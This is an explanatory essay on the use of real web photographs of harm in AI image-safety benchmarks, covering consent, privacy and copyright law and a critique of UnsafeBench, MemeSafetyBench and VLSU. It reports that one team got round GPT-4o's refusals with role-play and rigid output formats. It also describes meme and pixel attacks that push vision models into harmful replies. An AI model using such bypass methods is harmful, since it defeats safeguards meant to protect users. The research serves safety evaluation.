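# Real harmful images in AI safety datasets: consent, privacy, creators' rights and provenance

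## How harmful images enter safety datasets, and whose interests they touch

An image safety dataset is a collection of pictures, each with a label such as "safe", "violent" or "sexual", that researchers use to build and test systems for detecting harmful content. Many of the pictures are photographs of real people and show nudity, injuries, self-harm or hate symbols. Researchers have mostly taken them from the web without asking the person depicted or the creator. Here, "the person depicted" means anyone visible in the image, whether or not they know it is online, and "the creator" means the photographer, artist or publisher who made the image or holds the rights in it.

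There are two main kinds of system. An image safety classifier labels an image safe or unsafe, or assigns it to a category of harm. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text, so a user can ask it whether a picture is harmful. A classifier learns what a wound or a swastika looks like from labelled examples that someone has to supply. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) examined five widely used classifiers, at least three of which had learned from real photographs.

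Labelled harmful images are also needed to measure how often the filters that companies put on image generators fail. Qu and colleagues built UnsafeBench, a benchmark, or fixed set of test items for scoring and comparing models. They scored models by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier misses harmful images or flags harmless ones. The average was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. The best model they tried, OpenAI's GPT-4V, missed neo-Nazi symbols in tattoos, a failure that would probably have been hard to find without pictures of such tattoos. It is less clear that the pictures had to show real people, since about half of the images in UnsafeBench came from an online gallery of AI-generated images.

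### The usual pipeline

Most of these datasets are built through much the same steps. UnsafeBench is a convenient example because it reports the numbers.

1. The researchers choose categories of harm. Qu and colleagues took eleven from the content policy that OpenAI had written for its image generator DALL·E, among them hate, self-harm, sexual content, illegal activity and "political". A company's list of what its product should not draw thus settled which photographs of people went into a research collection.
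2. They write search terms. Qu and colleagues broke the policy's definitions into phrases and had a language model suggest more, which gave 158 keywords.
3. They download what the terms bring up, from a search engine, a forum or an existing collection. For real photographs Qu and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion image-text pairs from web pages.
4. They remove duplicates. This left 12,932 pictures, 5,815 of them from LAION-5B.
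5. People label the pictures. Three of the authors did this themselves, to spare anyone else the exposure. Two of them marked each picture safe, unsafe or unusable, and the third came in where they disagreed. In a second round they gave every unsafe picture one category, the predominant one if several fitted. Agreement was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They ended with 4,048 unsafe and 6,098 safe pictures and dropped the rest.
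6. They release the dataset as files, as a list of links, or under gated access, which means only to applicants whom they approve or who accept conditions. Qu and colleagues chose to share theirs on request and for research purposes.

By step 3, a photograph has already been through several stages of collection and processing. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages for CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B with 12.8 billion samples. The nonprofit Common Crawl archives web pages. The dataset's curators extract image addresses from the archive, together with the alt-text (the short description that a website attaches to an image for accessibility). They download the images, run automatic filters and a face detector, remove duplicates, and publish a table with each image's address, text and technical details such as size. The photographer's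 name may survive if somebody wrote it in the alt-text. Provenance, the record of where an image came from, who made it and on what terms, therefore tends to be thin even before a safety researcher starts searching. Deduplication can make this worse, because the program may keep a copy of a photograph that lacks the credit and remove one that has it.

Publishing a dataset as links rather than image files partly protects the people pictured. Each new user has to get the images from their hosts, so once a host deletes a photograph, later users can't download it from that link, though earlier users keep their copies. Publishing links also gives curators a way to decline responsibility. Hong and colleagues recount that when someone found their own medical records through LAION-5B and asked for their removal, one of the dataset's makers answered that the hosting website was responsible, because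 the curators hosted no images.

### One photograph and seven parties

Hong and colleagues, building on earlier work by Khan and Hanna, distinguish eleven roles in the life of a web image. Seven are enough here: the person depicted, the creator, the uploader, the host, the annotator, the researcher and the later user. One person can fill several roles.

In a hypothetical case, a police officer hits a protester with a baton at a march and cuts the protester's scalp. A news photographer takes a picture that clearly shows the blood and the protester's face, and a newspaper prints it with a caption giving the city and date. A stranger crops out the photographer's credit and reposts the picture on a forum. Two years later, a researcher collecting images for a "violence" category enters "bleeding head wound" into a search tool and finds the forum copy.

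The protester may have welcomed the photograph at the time, as evidence against the police, but may dread it now, with a new employer or a new government. Blurring the face might be enough, or the protester might want the picture removed. The photographer would like a credit and a fee, and quite possibly wants the picture seen as widely as possible, with the face visible. The uploader no longer cares about it. The forum's operators care about their terms of service and can delete the file, so they may be the only people the protester can usefully write to. The annotator has to look at the wound, and at hundreds like it. The researcher wants a sharp, unaltered picture that stays in the dataset, because scores on a benchmark that keeps changing are hard to compare. The later user wants the file without paperwork, perhaps for a purpose the researcher never considered, such as face recognition.

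Some of these interests conflict. Restoring the credit is fair to the photographer, but it can lead people to the caption, city and date, which make the protester easier to identify. Blurring the face helps the protester but alters the photographer's work and may spoil the test item. The label can also do harm, because an annotator who files the picture under "illegal activity" instead of "violence" is in effect accusing a recognisable person of breaking the law.

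### Three permissions

A person can give permission to be photographed, to have the picture published, and to have it used in research. These permissions are separate, though people often treat them as one or assume that each implies the next. A patient may let a surgeon photograph a wound for research but refuse publication. A couple may photograph each other in bed and agree to nothing beyond that. If one of them later posts the pictures, this is image-based sexual abuse (making, sharing or threatening to share intimate images without the consent of the person depicted), and their agreement to be photographed is no defence. The protester probably gave none of the three permissions. In many countries, news photographers can lawfully take and publish such a picture without asking, but that doesn't mean the person in it consented.

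The creator's permission is also separate, and researchers sometimes offer it in place of the others. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, call this the "Creative Commons fallacy". A Creative Commons licence is a standard notice that lets others copy a creator's work. It covers only copyright, so it cannot convey the consent of anyone pictured. Prabhu and Birhane cite a 2007 dispute, *Chang v. Virgin Mobile*, in which a schoolgirl's picture was used in an advertising campaign under such a licence. They also quote the Creative Commons organisation's view that "copyright is not a good tool to protect individual privacy".

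### Research ethics and the public-data exemption

American research rules largely treat a picture's publication as permission to use it in research. The main regulation, the Common Rule, governs research with human subjects that federal agencies conduct or support. It dates from 1991, and the agencies revised it heavily in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). It generally doesn't cover studies that a company funds itself. Where the rule applies in full, an ethics review board (called an institutional review board, or IRB, in the US) must approve the study, and researchers normally need their subjects' informed consent. Most scraped photographs fall outside these requirements because of how the rule defines a human subject.

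The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher either obtains information by intervening or interacting with the person, or obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates "identifiable private information". Information is private if it concerns behaviour in a setting where the person can reasonably expect that nobody is watching or recording, or if the person gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it to stay unpublished. It is identifiable if the researcher knows who the person is or may "readily" find out.

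The protester does not meet this test, because the researcher never interacts with them and people marching down a public street expect to be seen. The study therefore has no human subjects and does not need board review. Had the protester died of the wound, the test would not have applied at all, since it covers only living people. It also excludes the people shown in a dataset's pictures of corpses.

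An intimate photograph that a former partner has posted is a more troubling case. It is private information on any sensible reading, but the rule also has an exemption for secondary research, which means re-using material that someone collected for another purpose. Such research needs no consent if the identifiable private information is "publicly available", according to the wording reproduced in the University of Pittsburgh's *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4)*. Johns Hopkins Medicine, in *Research Using Publicly Available Data*, takes this to mean material that anyone can reach without special permission, including what is "searchable online". The exemption then doesn't depend on how the picture came to be online, so on a literal reading the former partner's upload is enough to make a private image exempt research material.

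An advisory committee to HHS considered a similar problem in 2013. Mentioning WikiLeaks, it told researchers and review boards to check that supposedly public data carried no restrictions on the proposed use. It also treated whatever people "intentionally post" as public unless law or a site's terms indicated otherwise, and gave postings on Flickr and YouTube as examples of public behaviour. The committee seems to have been thinking of people who post about themselves. It acknowledged that neither the regulations nor guidance defined the identifiability term "readily ascertained".

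The exemption can lead to more review for gated data than for public data, even though gating is the more careful form of release. The committee thought that restricting data to approved researchers would often rule out the exemption (it was reading the older wording, which also depended on public availability). So a university team that applies for a gated set of harmful images may need review, while a team that scrapes the same images from the open web may not.

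There is a case for leaving public data alone. The committee argued that research should not face stricter review merely because it uses the internet, and researchers have long compared open websites to public parks, where nobody expects privacy. Critics reply that this comparison has been stretched too far. Prabhu and Birhane, whose audit of the ImageNet dataset found voyeuristic photographs, want mandatory review boards for anyone who assembles a large image collection. Hong and colleagues argue that lawmakers should narrow the phrase "publicly available" in privacy statutes. They point out that people may not know a picture of them is online, and that an offer to remove it on request helps only those who do. The Congressional Research Service says lawmakers may consider whether the Common Rule protects people well enough when researchers re-use identifiable private information to develop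 AI, and whether its notion of identifiability still works now that AI makes it easier to re-identify supposedly anonymous people.

The critics look right about photographs. The park comparison suits a man who posts his opinions under his own name, but not a woman whose former partner posted her picture, and a great many people in harmful images are in her position. Review would not have to mean tracing everyone pictured, because a board can waive consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights and welfare, and the research would otherwise be impracticable. "Minimal" means no greater than the risks of daily life, and someone outside the project would have to ask whether copying a stolen nude photograph into a dataset meets that standard.

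Ethics review does not guarantee that anyone considers the people in the images. Qu and colleagues, most of whom work at a German research centre, report that their ethics board approved the study and saw no ethical issue as long as annotators did not encounter images that are illegal to view or own, such as child sexual abuse material (CSAM). That condition protects the annotators but does not address the interests of the people pictured.

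### Data protection in Europe

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a recognisable photograph of a living person is personal data, even after publication, so a researcher needs a legal basis to collect it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, explains how this applies to science in its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). Under the draft, scientific research, commercial or not, can count as a "legitimate interest", and it often carries heavy weight when balanced against the interests of the people concerned. The researcher must still consider what those people would reasonably expect and adopt safeguards.

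The GDPR also prohibits processing "special categories" of data, including data on health, sex life, sexual orientation, political opinions, religion and ethnic origin, unless an exception applies. The EDPB includes data from which someone could deduce such facts. On that reading, the protester's photograph probably counts as data on both health and political opinions, because it shows a wound and a march. A picture of self-harm is health data, and the prohibition will also cover many sexual images.

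Three exceptions matter for research. The first is explicit consent, which a scraped dataset does not have. The second covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The EDPB sets a high threshold for this: the person must have meant, by a clear affirmative act, to open the data to the general public, and researchers should check how the platform's settings work before assuming so. A video blogger's own post can qualify, but a photo published by a friend or relative does not, and the same reasoning excludes one published by a news photographer or a former partner. The third is national or EU law that specifically permits research. The EDPB gives examples from Germany, France, Denmark, Italy and other countries, but has not reviewed them. In Europe, the lawfulness of using most scraped photographs of harm therefore seems to depend on a national statute and its safeguards.

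American and European rules therefore differ slightly in how they treat published images. Both can loosen the restrictions on research, but under the Common Rule it hardly matters who published the image, whereas this GDPR exception applies only if the person depicted did.

Under Article 14, researchers who obtain personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned must also inform that person. With scraped photographs this is close to self-defeating, since a researcher would have to identify the protester in order to notify them. The article makes exceptions where notice is impossible, would take disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the research, but the EDPB wants researchers to read these narrowly. Signs of disproportionate effort include a very large number of people, contact details that nobody can reasonably find, and data more than ten years old. A big scraped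 collection would often show at least the first two. The exception removes only the duty to notify each person individually. Researchers should still give public notice, for instance on a website, through advertising, or through associations that represent the people concerned. The EDPB mentions patient organisations and trade unions; for intimate images, groups that support victims of image-based abuse would be the obvious counterpart. A web page does little to protect a protester who has no reason to visit it, though it does let journalists and auditors see that the dataset exists.

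The draft also requires researchers to use anonymised or pseudonymised data where it will serve, and directly identifying data only where strictly necessary and proportionate. If a violence classifier performs just as well when trained on images with blurred faces, its developers will struggle to justify keeping the unblurred versions.

All of this may change. The EDPB's consultation on its draft ran until 25 June 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026). In November 2025, the European Commission had also proposed amendments to the GDPR itself, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. They would define scientific research in the regulation for the first time, according to the law firm William Fry's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package*. They would also treat data as personal only if the organisation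 holding it could identify the person, as Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* describes. For image datasets, the second change could have mattered more, because a team with no realistic means of naming the protester might have argued that the photograph was not personal data in its hands.

The member states did not accept it and kept the existing definition of personal data in the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents that position as a simplification. The Brussels Times article *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the text also contains a principle-based definition of scientific research, targeted exemptions from some obligations for research, and a derogation, with added safeguards, for sensitive data in developing and operating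 AI systems.

The privacy group noyb attacked the result two days later in *AI* (2026). It objected mainly to a new article that would automatically give companies an overriding legitimate interest in processing personal data "in the context of AI", without having to ask anyone. noyb is a campaigning organisation and its language is heated, but such a presumption would apply to safety classifiers as well as chatbots. Special categories of data would still need their own exception, so the derogation for sensitive data probably matters more for pictures of wounds, self-harm and sex. When the member states settled their text, the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position, so negotiations between the two could not begin.

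## Three safety benchmarks built from real web images, and what realism adds

Researchers who collect real pictures of harm usually defend the practice by appealing to realism. They argue that people send AI systems photographs and memes, so a test made of artificial pictures may miss the failures that matter. The technical term is ecological validity, which is how closely a test resembles the conditions in which people really use a system. The argument also matters legally, because the EDPB's draft guidelines would let researchers use directly identifying data only where strictly necessary. Three benchmarks built from real web images give some idea of how strong the realism argument is.

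### How the researchers assembled the images

To build UnsafeBench, described in the previous section, Qu and colleagues ran their 158 search terms on LAION-5B and Lexica, a gallery of pictures that users had made with generators such as Stable Diffusion. Lexica supplied 7,117 of the 12,932 images. Vicuna-33b, a language model they chose because it complied more readily with sensitive requests, suggested many of the terms.

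The search terms were not very accurate. Annotators judged only 1,832 of the 5,815 web images unsafe and 3,228 safe, and discarded the rest. The safe images stayed in the dataset as counterexamples, so it probably includes many people whose pictures show nothing harmful but turned up in a search for harmful ones. The published paper reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.697, usually read as substantial agreement between annotators, while the preprint by Qu and colleagues reported 0.47 for the same numbers of images and labels.

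MemeSafetyBench tests whether VLMs will carry out a harmful request that comes with a meme. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?*, took the memes from the datasets of nine earlier papers, including one on detecting misogyny and one on hate speech in images from the war between Russia and Ukraine. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini sorted each meme into a category of harm and listed keywords for it. A larger model, GPT-4o, then wrote requests to go with the meme, such as a request for fake news or a scam email. GPT-4o typically refused to write these, so the researchers got round its safeguards by using role-play and demanding a rigid output format. The benchmark has 50,430 pairs of image and request, of which 46,599 are harmful and 3,831 harmless. One meme can appear in several pairs, so the total doesn't show how many images the benchmark contains or how many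 people appear in them.

Apple's *VLSU* (Vision Language Safety Understanding; Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) pairs 8,187 web images, each used once, with short texts. It labels the image, the text and the combination separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. "Borderline" covers material that touches on a harmful subject for information or education. The separate labels matter because a harmless image and a harmless text can be dangerous together, as when a user sends a picture of a rooftop and wonders what falling feels like.

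Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues' preprint *VLSU* (2025) describes the collection in detail. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the search terms. For unsafe images, the researchers told it to be as harmful as possible and gave "knife in body" as an example. They searched 3.6 billion images that Apple's own web crawler had gathered. GPT-4o then cut the candidate pairs to 10,000, and a pool of 225 trained annotators graded the texts and combinations. One author graded all the images. More than half of the images in the benchmark (4,222) were safe, 1,873 were borderline and 2,092 were unsafe.

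| | UnsafeBench | MemeSafetyBench | VLSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of real images | LAION-5B | Datasets from nine earlier papers | Apple's web crawl |
| Size | 10,146 labelled images, about half of them real | 50,430 pairs of meme and request | 8,187 pairs of image and text |
| What a model does | Labels the image | Answers the request | Labels the pair |
| Release | On request, for research | For research only | Public list of links |

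### What the ethics statements cover

The fullest safeguards in these papers are for the people who had to look at the images. Qu and colleagues limited their own exposure, scheduled breaks and held regular mental health check-ins. Palaskar and colleagues report that Apple's annotators could skip any item or leave the project without consequences for their jobs, and that they had daily time limits, image-blurring tools and round-the-clock access to support. Lee and colleagues address ethical oversight in one sentence, stating that all their human research fell under the appropriate review board exemptions.

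Oversight settles on annotators because they are the people researchers deal with directly, and the American definition of a human subject depends largely on such contact. Apple's paper includes a datasheet, a standard questionnaire about how a dataset was made. Asked there whether an ethics board or similar body had reviewed the collection, Palaskar and colleagues answered only that their annotators are full-time employees who undergo several ethical review processes.

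#### Illegal images

Qu and colleagues' ethics board required that annotators see no illegal images, and the team writes that child sexual abuse materials "do not exist in our dataset". They don't explain how they know. The main text of their paper doesn't describe any hash matching, which compares a short fingerprint of each image with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images. They may be relying on having looked at every picture. That would probably catch the obvious cases, but nobody can reliably tell a seventeen-year-old from a nineteen-year-old by eye, and an annotator who recognises an illegal image has already seen it, which is what the board wanted to prevent. Care was needed because their source, LAION-5B, turned out to contain such images, as did the NudeNet dataset, which they used as an additional test set.

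Palaskar and colleagues computed fingerprints of their images but report using them only to remove duplicates. Checking the same images against a list of known abuse material would have taken little extra work.

#### The people in the pictures

Lee and colleagues address privacy by stating that their data "do not contain any user information". This is true if "user information" means names and account details, but harder to accept if it includes faces, because memes often pair a stranger's photograph with a joke at their expense. Reusing older datasets doesn't solve this problem, since the people pictured are no more likely to have agreed to the second use than to the first.

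Apple's datasheet includes a standard question about whether limits apply to keeping the data if the dataset relates to people, for instance because the researchers told those people that it would be deleted after a certain time. Palaskar and colleagues answered "N/A". That answer seems wrong for a dataset with 757 pairs in the category of explicit sexual material and 556 in the category of gore, since many of those pictures probably show people, even if some of them are harmless.

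The one principle in their ethics statement is that the researchers used only images already on the internet and generated no new harmful ones. This has some value for viewers, because a convincing fake of a stabbing adds another violent picture to those in circulation. For the person who was stabbed, though, a generated image ought to be preferable, because it usually exposes nobody in particular, while the real photograph gains a new audience and a label each time someone adds it to a dataset. The statement focuses on limiting the number of harmful images in the world and does not address what further copying does to the people in them.

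#### Creators

UnsafeBench's ethics text does not mention photographers, artists or copyright. Lee and colleagues state that "there are no known copyright issues" with their memes, and their only support is that the images came from public datasets. But a meme usually has at least two creators, the photographer and the person who added the caption, and public availability shows only that nobody has stopped the distribution. To clear the rights, someone would have to trace the original photographs. A later section describes another option, licensing pictures in advance.

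VLSU's position is harder to understand. Palaskar and colleagues release the dataset under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and altered versions, and say that the images "adhere to their original license". Yet they answer "N/A" to the datasheet's question about whether third parties have imposed intellectual property restrictions on the data. If the original licences still apply, third parties have imposed restrictions. A later user would also struggle to follow those licences, because each entry is listed as containing a link, a text, labels and an identifier, with no field for the creator or the licence terms.

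The crawler did respect robots.txt, a file that website owners can use to tell automated programs to stay away. This gives site owners some control, but a photographer whose work someone else has reposted has no say in that file, and neither does the person in the photograph.

#### Access and deletion

Palaskar and colleagues wrote in their preprint that they planned to release VLSU through gated access. The final paper omits this plan, and its datasheet describes the dataset as public and distributed through the code-sharing site GitHub.

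VLSU's links should stop working for future users once a host deletes a photograph. But the datasheet tells users they can retrieve missing images from the Web Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages. This helps researchers compare scores from year to year, which they can't do if the benchmark slowly loses items. However, the advice doesn't distinguish between images lost because a server failed and images removed at a victim's request. Adding a list of withdrawn items that users should not try to recover would keep most of the benefit.

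### Real and generated images in UnsafeBench

UnsafeBench provides the most direct evidence on realism because half of its images are real and half are AI-generated. If generated images could replace real ones, classifiers should score about the same on both halves. The F1 scores for sexual images and the descriptions of training data below come from Qu and colleagues.

| Classifier | Learned from | Real images | Generated images |
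|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | Real images | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| NSFW_Detector | Real images | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| SD_Filter | Not stated | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| MultiHeaded | Generated images | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA (VLM) | General data | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| InstructBLIP (VLM) | General data | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4V (VLM) | General data | 0.866 | 0.827 |

The scores do differ, and each classifier did worse on the kind of image missing from its training data. NudeNet and NSFW_Detector were trained only on real pictures, and MultiHeaded only on generated ones. Qu and colleagues call this a distribution shift, meaning that the test images differ systematically from the training images. They also found that the generated images were noisier and more complex than the real ones, and that a model that sorts pictures by content placed the two groups apart.

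Averages can hide large differences between scores on real and generated images within a category. Qu and colleagues give GPT-4V an overall score of 0.712 on real images and 0.707 on generated ones. But for hate the score fell from 0.556 on real images to 0.254 on generated ones, and for political images it rose from 0.605 to 0.909. A developer who tested only on generated images would have estimated the overall score on real images almost exactly, but would have greatly underestimated the score for hate and overestimated the score for political images.

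This comparison is weaker evidence for using real images than it first appears. The same search for a hate symbol might return a photograph of a tattoo from a web crawl and a fantasy poster from an art gallery, so some of the gap may be due to subject matter. About 36% of the labelled real images are unsafe, compared with 44% of the generated ones, and F1 tends to rise with that proportion even when the classifier is no better. Nearly all the gallery's pictures came from Stable Diffusion, and later generators make more convincing photographs, so the gap may well be smaller now.

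Qu and colleagues ran a small experiment that tried to hold the subject fixed while changing style and layout. They had noticed that many of the generated images that classifiers got wrong looked like paintings, and many were grids of smaller pictures. They took 40 real images, half sexual and half violent, that the classifiers trained on real images had labelled correctly. They used Stable Diffusion to repaint each image as an oil painting at six strengths, and also arranged each original in grids of three sizes. After they discarded cases where the content had changed, 17 originals and 153 variations remained. Accuracy generally fell as the style became more painterly or the grid larger.

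The result is believable but narrow. The researchers had picked originals that the classifiers got right, so the scores started at 100% and could only go down. They varied style and layout, and a grid of four copies of a photograph is artificial only in its arrangement. The experiment shows that a painting of a wound is a poor substitute for a photograph of one, but it didn't test generated images that look like photographs. Each repainted picture also started from a photograph of a real person, so making substitutes this way wouldn't spare the people depicted.

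The researchers also attacked the classifiers by making tiny changes to the pixels that push a model towards the wrong answer. Except for InstructBLIP, the classifiers were easier to fool with generated images. The widely used Q16, for example, kept 41.7% of its correct answers on real images and 35.7% on generated ones, averaged over four kinds of pixel change. Testing only on generated images would therefore make most of these classifiers look somewhat more fragile than they are on real ones.

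#### Training a classifier and testing it

UnsafeBench's results suggest that training and testing may not need the same pictures, though arguments for realism often assume they do. MultiHeaded was trained only on generated images, yet it scored 0.692 on real sexual images, ahead of the 0.650 scored by NudeNet, which was trained on 160,000 labelled images. On this evidence, a developer can build a usable nudity detector without collecting nude photographs of real people, which are among the most sensitive images in any dataset.

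Real people's pictures still contributed to MultiHeaded, though at an earlier stage and without labels such as "explicit", because it builds on CLIP, a general image model trained on 400 million captioned web images. NudeNet's makers, by contrast, trained it from scratch. MultiHeaded's advantage also did not extend to violence. On real violent images it scored 0.247, against 0.693 for Q16, which also builds on CLIP but was trained on real photographs. The two classifiers define harm differently, so this comparison isn't clean either, but the gap is large.

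Testing on generated images alone would not have revealed MultiHeaded's weakness on violence, since it scored 0.533 on those. The case for real images is therefore stronger for testing than for training. That matters for the people depicted, because a test set can be much smaller than a training set, and its makers can keep it on their own servers and run other people's models on it. UnsafeBench has 1,832 unsafe real images, so checking where each one came from would be tedious but possible.

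### Memes compared with generated pictures

Lee and colleagues claim more broadly that memes get past a model's safeguards more easily than the artificial pictures in most VLM benchmarks. They gave five open VLMs 514 of their harmful requests with different kinds of image. Another model, WildGuard, judged whether each reply was harmful. In one setting the VLM received the image and request together, and in the other it described the image before receiving the request. The table gives the average percentage of harmful replies.

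| Image | Image and request together | Request after a description |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | not applicable |
| Harmful words drawn as a picture | 48.3 | 45.3 |
| Generated scene | 51.2 | 39.8 |
| Generated scene with words | 54.2 | 46.5 |
| Meme | 59.0 | 47.0 |

Memes produce the highest rate of harmful replies in both columns. In the first column, adding a generated scene with words raises the rate by 22.6 points over no image, and using a meme instead adds another 4.8. Most of the increase therefore appears with generated scenes too. In the second column, the memes' lead shrinks to half a point, or about 14 replies out of 2,570. Individual models also differ from the average. When the request came with the image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same share of harmful replies to memes as to generated scenes with words. In the two-step setting, LLaVA-1.6-7B gave a smaller share of harmful replies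 to memes (62.8%) than to generated scenes with words (67.1%).

Even the 4.8 points may have little to do with realism, because the comparison also changes how well the picture fits the request. GPT-4o wrote each request around a particular meme, using its keywords, while the researchers drew the other pictures at random from the matching harm category of an older benchmark, MM-SafetyBench. For example, a request for a fake news story about a politician's illness fits a meme mocking that politician's health, but it probably doesn't fit a random generated scene about misinformation. The model may hesitate over the second pairing because the message makes less sense.

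Separating these explanations would take little work. Researchers could swap the memes within each category, so that they fit the requests no better than the generated scenes do. If the memes' lead then disappeared, their better fit would explain it. Researchers could also generate a new picture from each meme's keywords, keep the same caption, and check whether the original still did better.

Realism also means something different here than in UnsafeBench. A meme is real in the sense that people share it, even if it is a cartoon or a film still. If the danger lies in the irony, the caption and the cultural reference, a newly drawn meme with a fictional character might work equally well as a test. The experiment supports testing models on the kinds of images people actually send, but it provides no evidence that the face in a meme has to belong to a real person.

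The effect also seems to depend on the model. In the main experiment, adding a meme raised the harmful rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 18.1% to 50.9%, but that of the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B only from 1.9% to 8.8%. All the models tested in the 2025 studies, including UnsafeBench, have since been superseded. The figures still help show how the choice of images can change a result, but they aren't estimates of how current models behave.

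### Why VLSU is difficult

Palaskar and colleagues chose real images for VLSU partly so that models could not pick up on the telltale flaws of synthetic ones. VLSU was much harder than earlier benchmarks. The best F1 score among seventeen models was 74.6%, compared with 91% for human annotators, while the best models scored above 95% on three older benchmarks. These scores alone don't show that the real images made VLSU harder.

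The labels explain the lower scores on VLSU better than realism does. In the three older benchmarks every item is unsafe, so a model can get a perfect score by calling everything unsafe. In VLSU about two thirds of the pairs are safe or borderline, and the researchers counted borderline pairs as safe for this comparison, so a model that labels too much as unsafe scores badly. GLM-4.1V, a Chinese open model, had the highest score of any model on MSTS, one of the older benchmarks, with 99.8%, and the lowest on VLSU, with 51.9%. MSTS does not rely on generated images either, so realism is unlikely to explain the gap.

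VLSU's results support this. Models were right about 90% of the time when the image, the text and the combination were all unsafe. When a safe image and a safe text made an unsafe combination, accuracy fell to between 20% and 55%. In 34% of the errors on the combination, the model had judged the image and the text correctly on their own. The hardest items are therefore ones like the rooftop example, where the photograph itself harms nobody. Researchers can test this ability with pictures that have no people in them, or with new ones they take themselves.

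The remaining 2,092 images are unsafe, and there is a good argument that generated pictures could not replace some of them. In one of VLSU's examples of excessive refusal, a user asks in what period an event took place. A model ought to answer such a question about a photograph of a historical atrocity, but VLSU found that models often treat educational questions as harmful when they come with a disturbing picture. A generated picture of an atrocity has no date, so a test that asked for one would reward the model for making something up. The same goes for war reporting and evidence of police violence, because the test depends partly on the picture being real.

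The argument doesn't extend to explicit sexual images, because a user's question about them rarely depends on whether the event happened, but VLSU collects images the same way for every category. It cites a 2024 study of training images by Geng and colleagues to support using real images over generated ones, but the benchmark contains no generated versions for comparison.

### Changing only the picture

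A Japanese study comes closer to testing the effect of realism, although it tests the effect of localising pictures instead. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) translated most of MSTS into Japanese and replaced 82 of its pictures with Japanese equivalents, such as a 10,000-yen note in place of a foreign banknote. They then gave five models the same requests with the original picture and with the Japanese one. This avoids the main problem with the meme comparison, because the request stays the same and both pictures fit it.

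Two native speakers scored each reply on a five-point scale, and a third person settled disagreements. Scores of 1 and 2 meant a safety violation, 3 meant safe but useless, and 4 and 5 meant safe and useful. The comparison covered 37 requests for each model.

| Model | Violations, original | Violations, local | Useful, original | Useful, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.9% | 2.7% | 88.6% | 78.4% |
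| GPT-5 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 83.9% | 75.0% |
| InternVL3 | 22.9% | 24.3% | 40.0% | 5.4% |
| LLM-JP-4-VL | 5.7% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 5.7% | 16.2% | 54.3% | 32.4% |

The local pictures did not significantly change how often any model broke the safety rules. But they made replies less useful for every model that had given useful ones to begin with, and the drop was statistically significant for InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL. The models recognised the two sets of pictures about equally well, so a failure to recognise the local ones doesn't seem to explain the drop. Noe and colleagues suggest that their requests were too general for local knowledge to affect safety much.

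With 37 requests, the study could detect only a large change in safety. Qwen3-VL's rise from 5.7% to 16.2% amounts to about four extra violations, which could be chance or a real weakness. Both sets of pictures were ordinary rather than generated, so the study doesn't test whether artificial pictures would do as well. It does show that swapping one realistic picture for another of the same kind of thing can considerably change the quality of the answers. A difference between one real and one generated picture therefore proves little, and a fair comparison would need several of each for every request.

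The researchers also tested each question with words in place of the picture. For example, a user might ask "Should I jump in front of this?" with a photograph of a train, or ask the same question and name the train. The three open models had nearly the same rate of violations in both versions, but they more often gave a curt or irrelevant reply to the picture. Gemini 3 Flash was slightly less safe with the picture. This effect is much smaller than the one Lee and colleagues found when they added memes, perhaps because the version without an image in their study left out the information the meme supplied. This suggests that part of an image's apparent effect comes from the information it contains.

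Any experiment that compares matched real and generated pictures would also have to check that the models recognise what both show. Of 38 replies in which a model had plainly misread the picture, Noe and colleagues found that 25 were safe but useless, nine were unsafe, and four were still safe and useful. If a generated picture is harder to read, a model can therefore appear safer with it merely because it has misread it.

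The Japanese team also did more to address creators' rights than the three benchmark teams did. Contractors took the new pictures or an agency supplied them, and the researchers own all the rights. In their ethics section, they discuss only the workers who translated and rated the material, not whether anyone recognisable in the new pictures agreed to appear. They could buy or commission photographs fairly easily because their examples show things like banknotes and bottles of bleach, which become dangerous only when paired with the question. They left out MSTS's 35 images on sex-related crimes, which they considered inappropriate to include or to show to annotators.

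## Child abuse images found in NudeNet and LAION-5B

NudeNet is the name of both a nudity classifier, one of those that UnsafeBench compared, and the image collection used to train it. The collection contains more than 700,000 pictures from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. From June 2019 anyone could download it from Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for research data, and researchers who wanted to filter out sexual images did so for six years. In October 2025 a Canadian charity announced that nearly 680 of the pictures were known or suspected abusive images of minors.

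The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's announcement, *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, gives a partial breakdown. More than 120 images showed identified or known victims, including some Canadian and American survivors. Nearly 70 focused on the genital or anal area of children who were, or appeared to be, pre-pubescent, and more than 130 on that of older minors. Some showed sexual acts. The Centre doesn't say how much these groups overlap.

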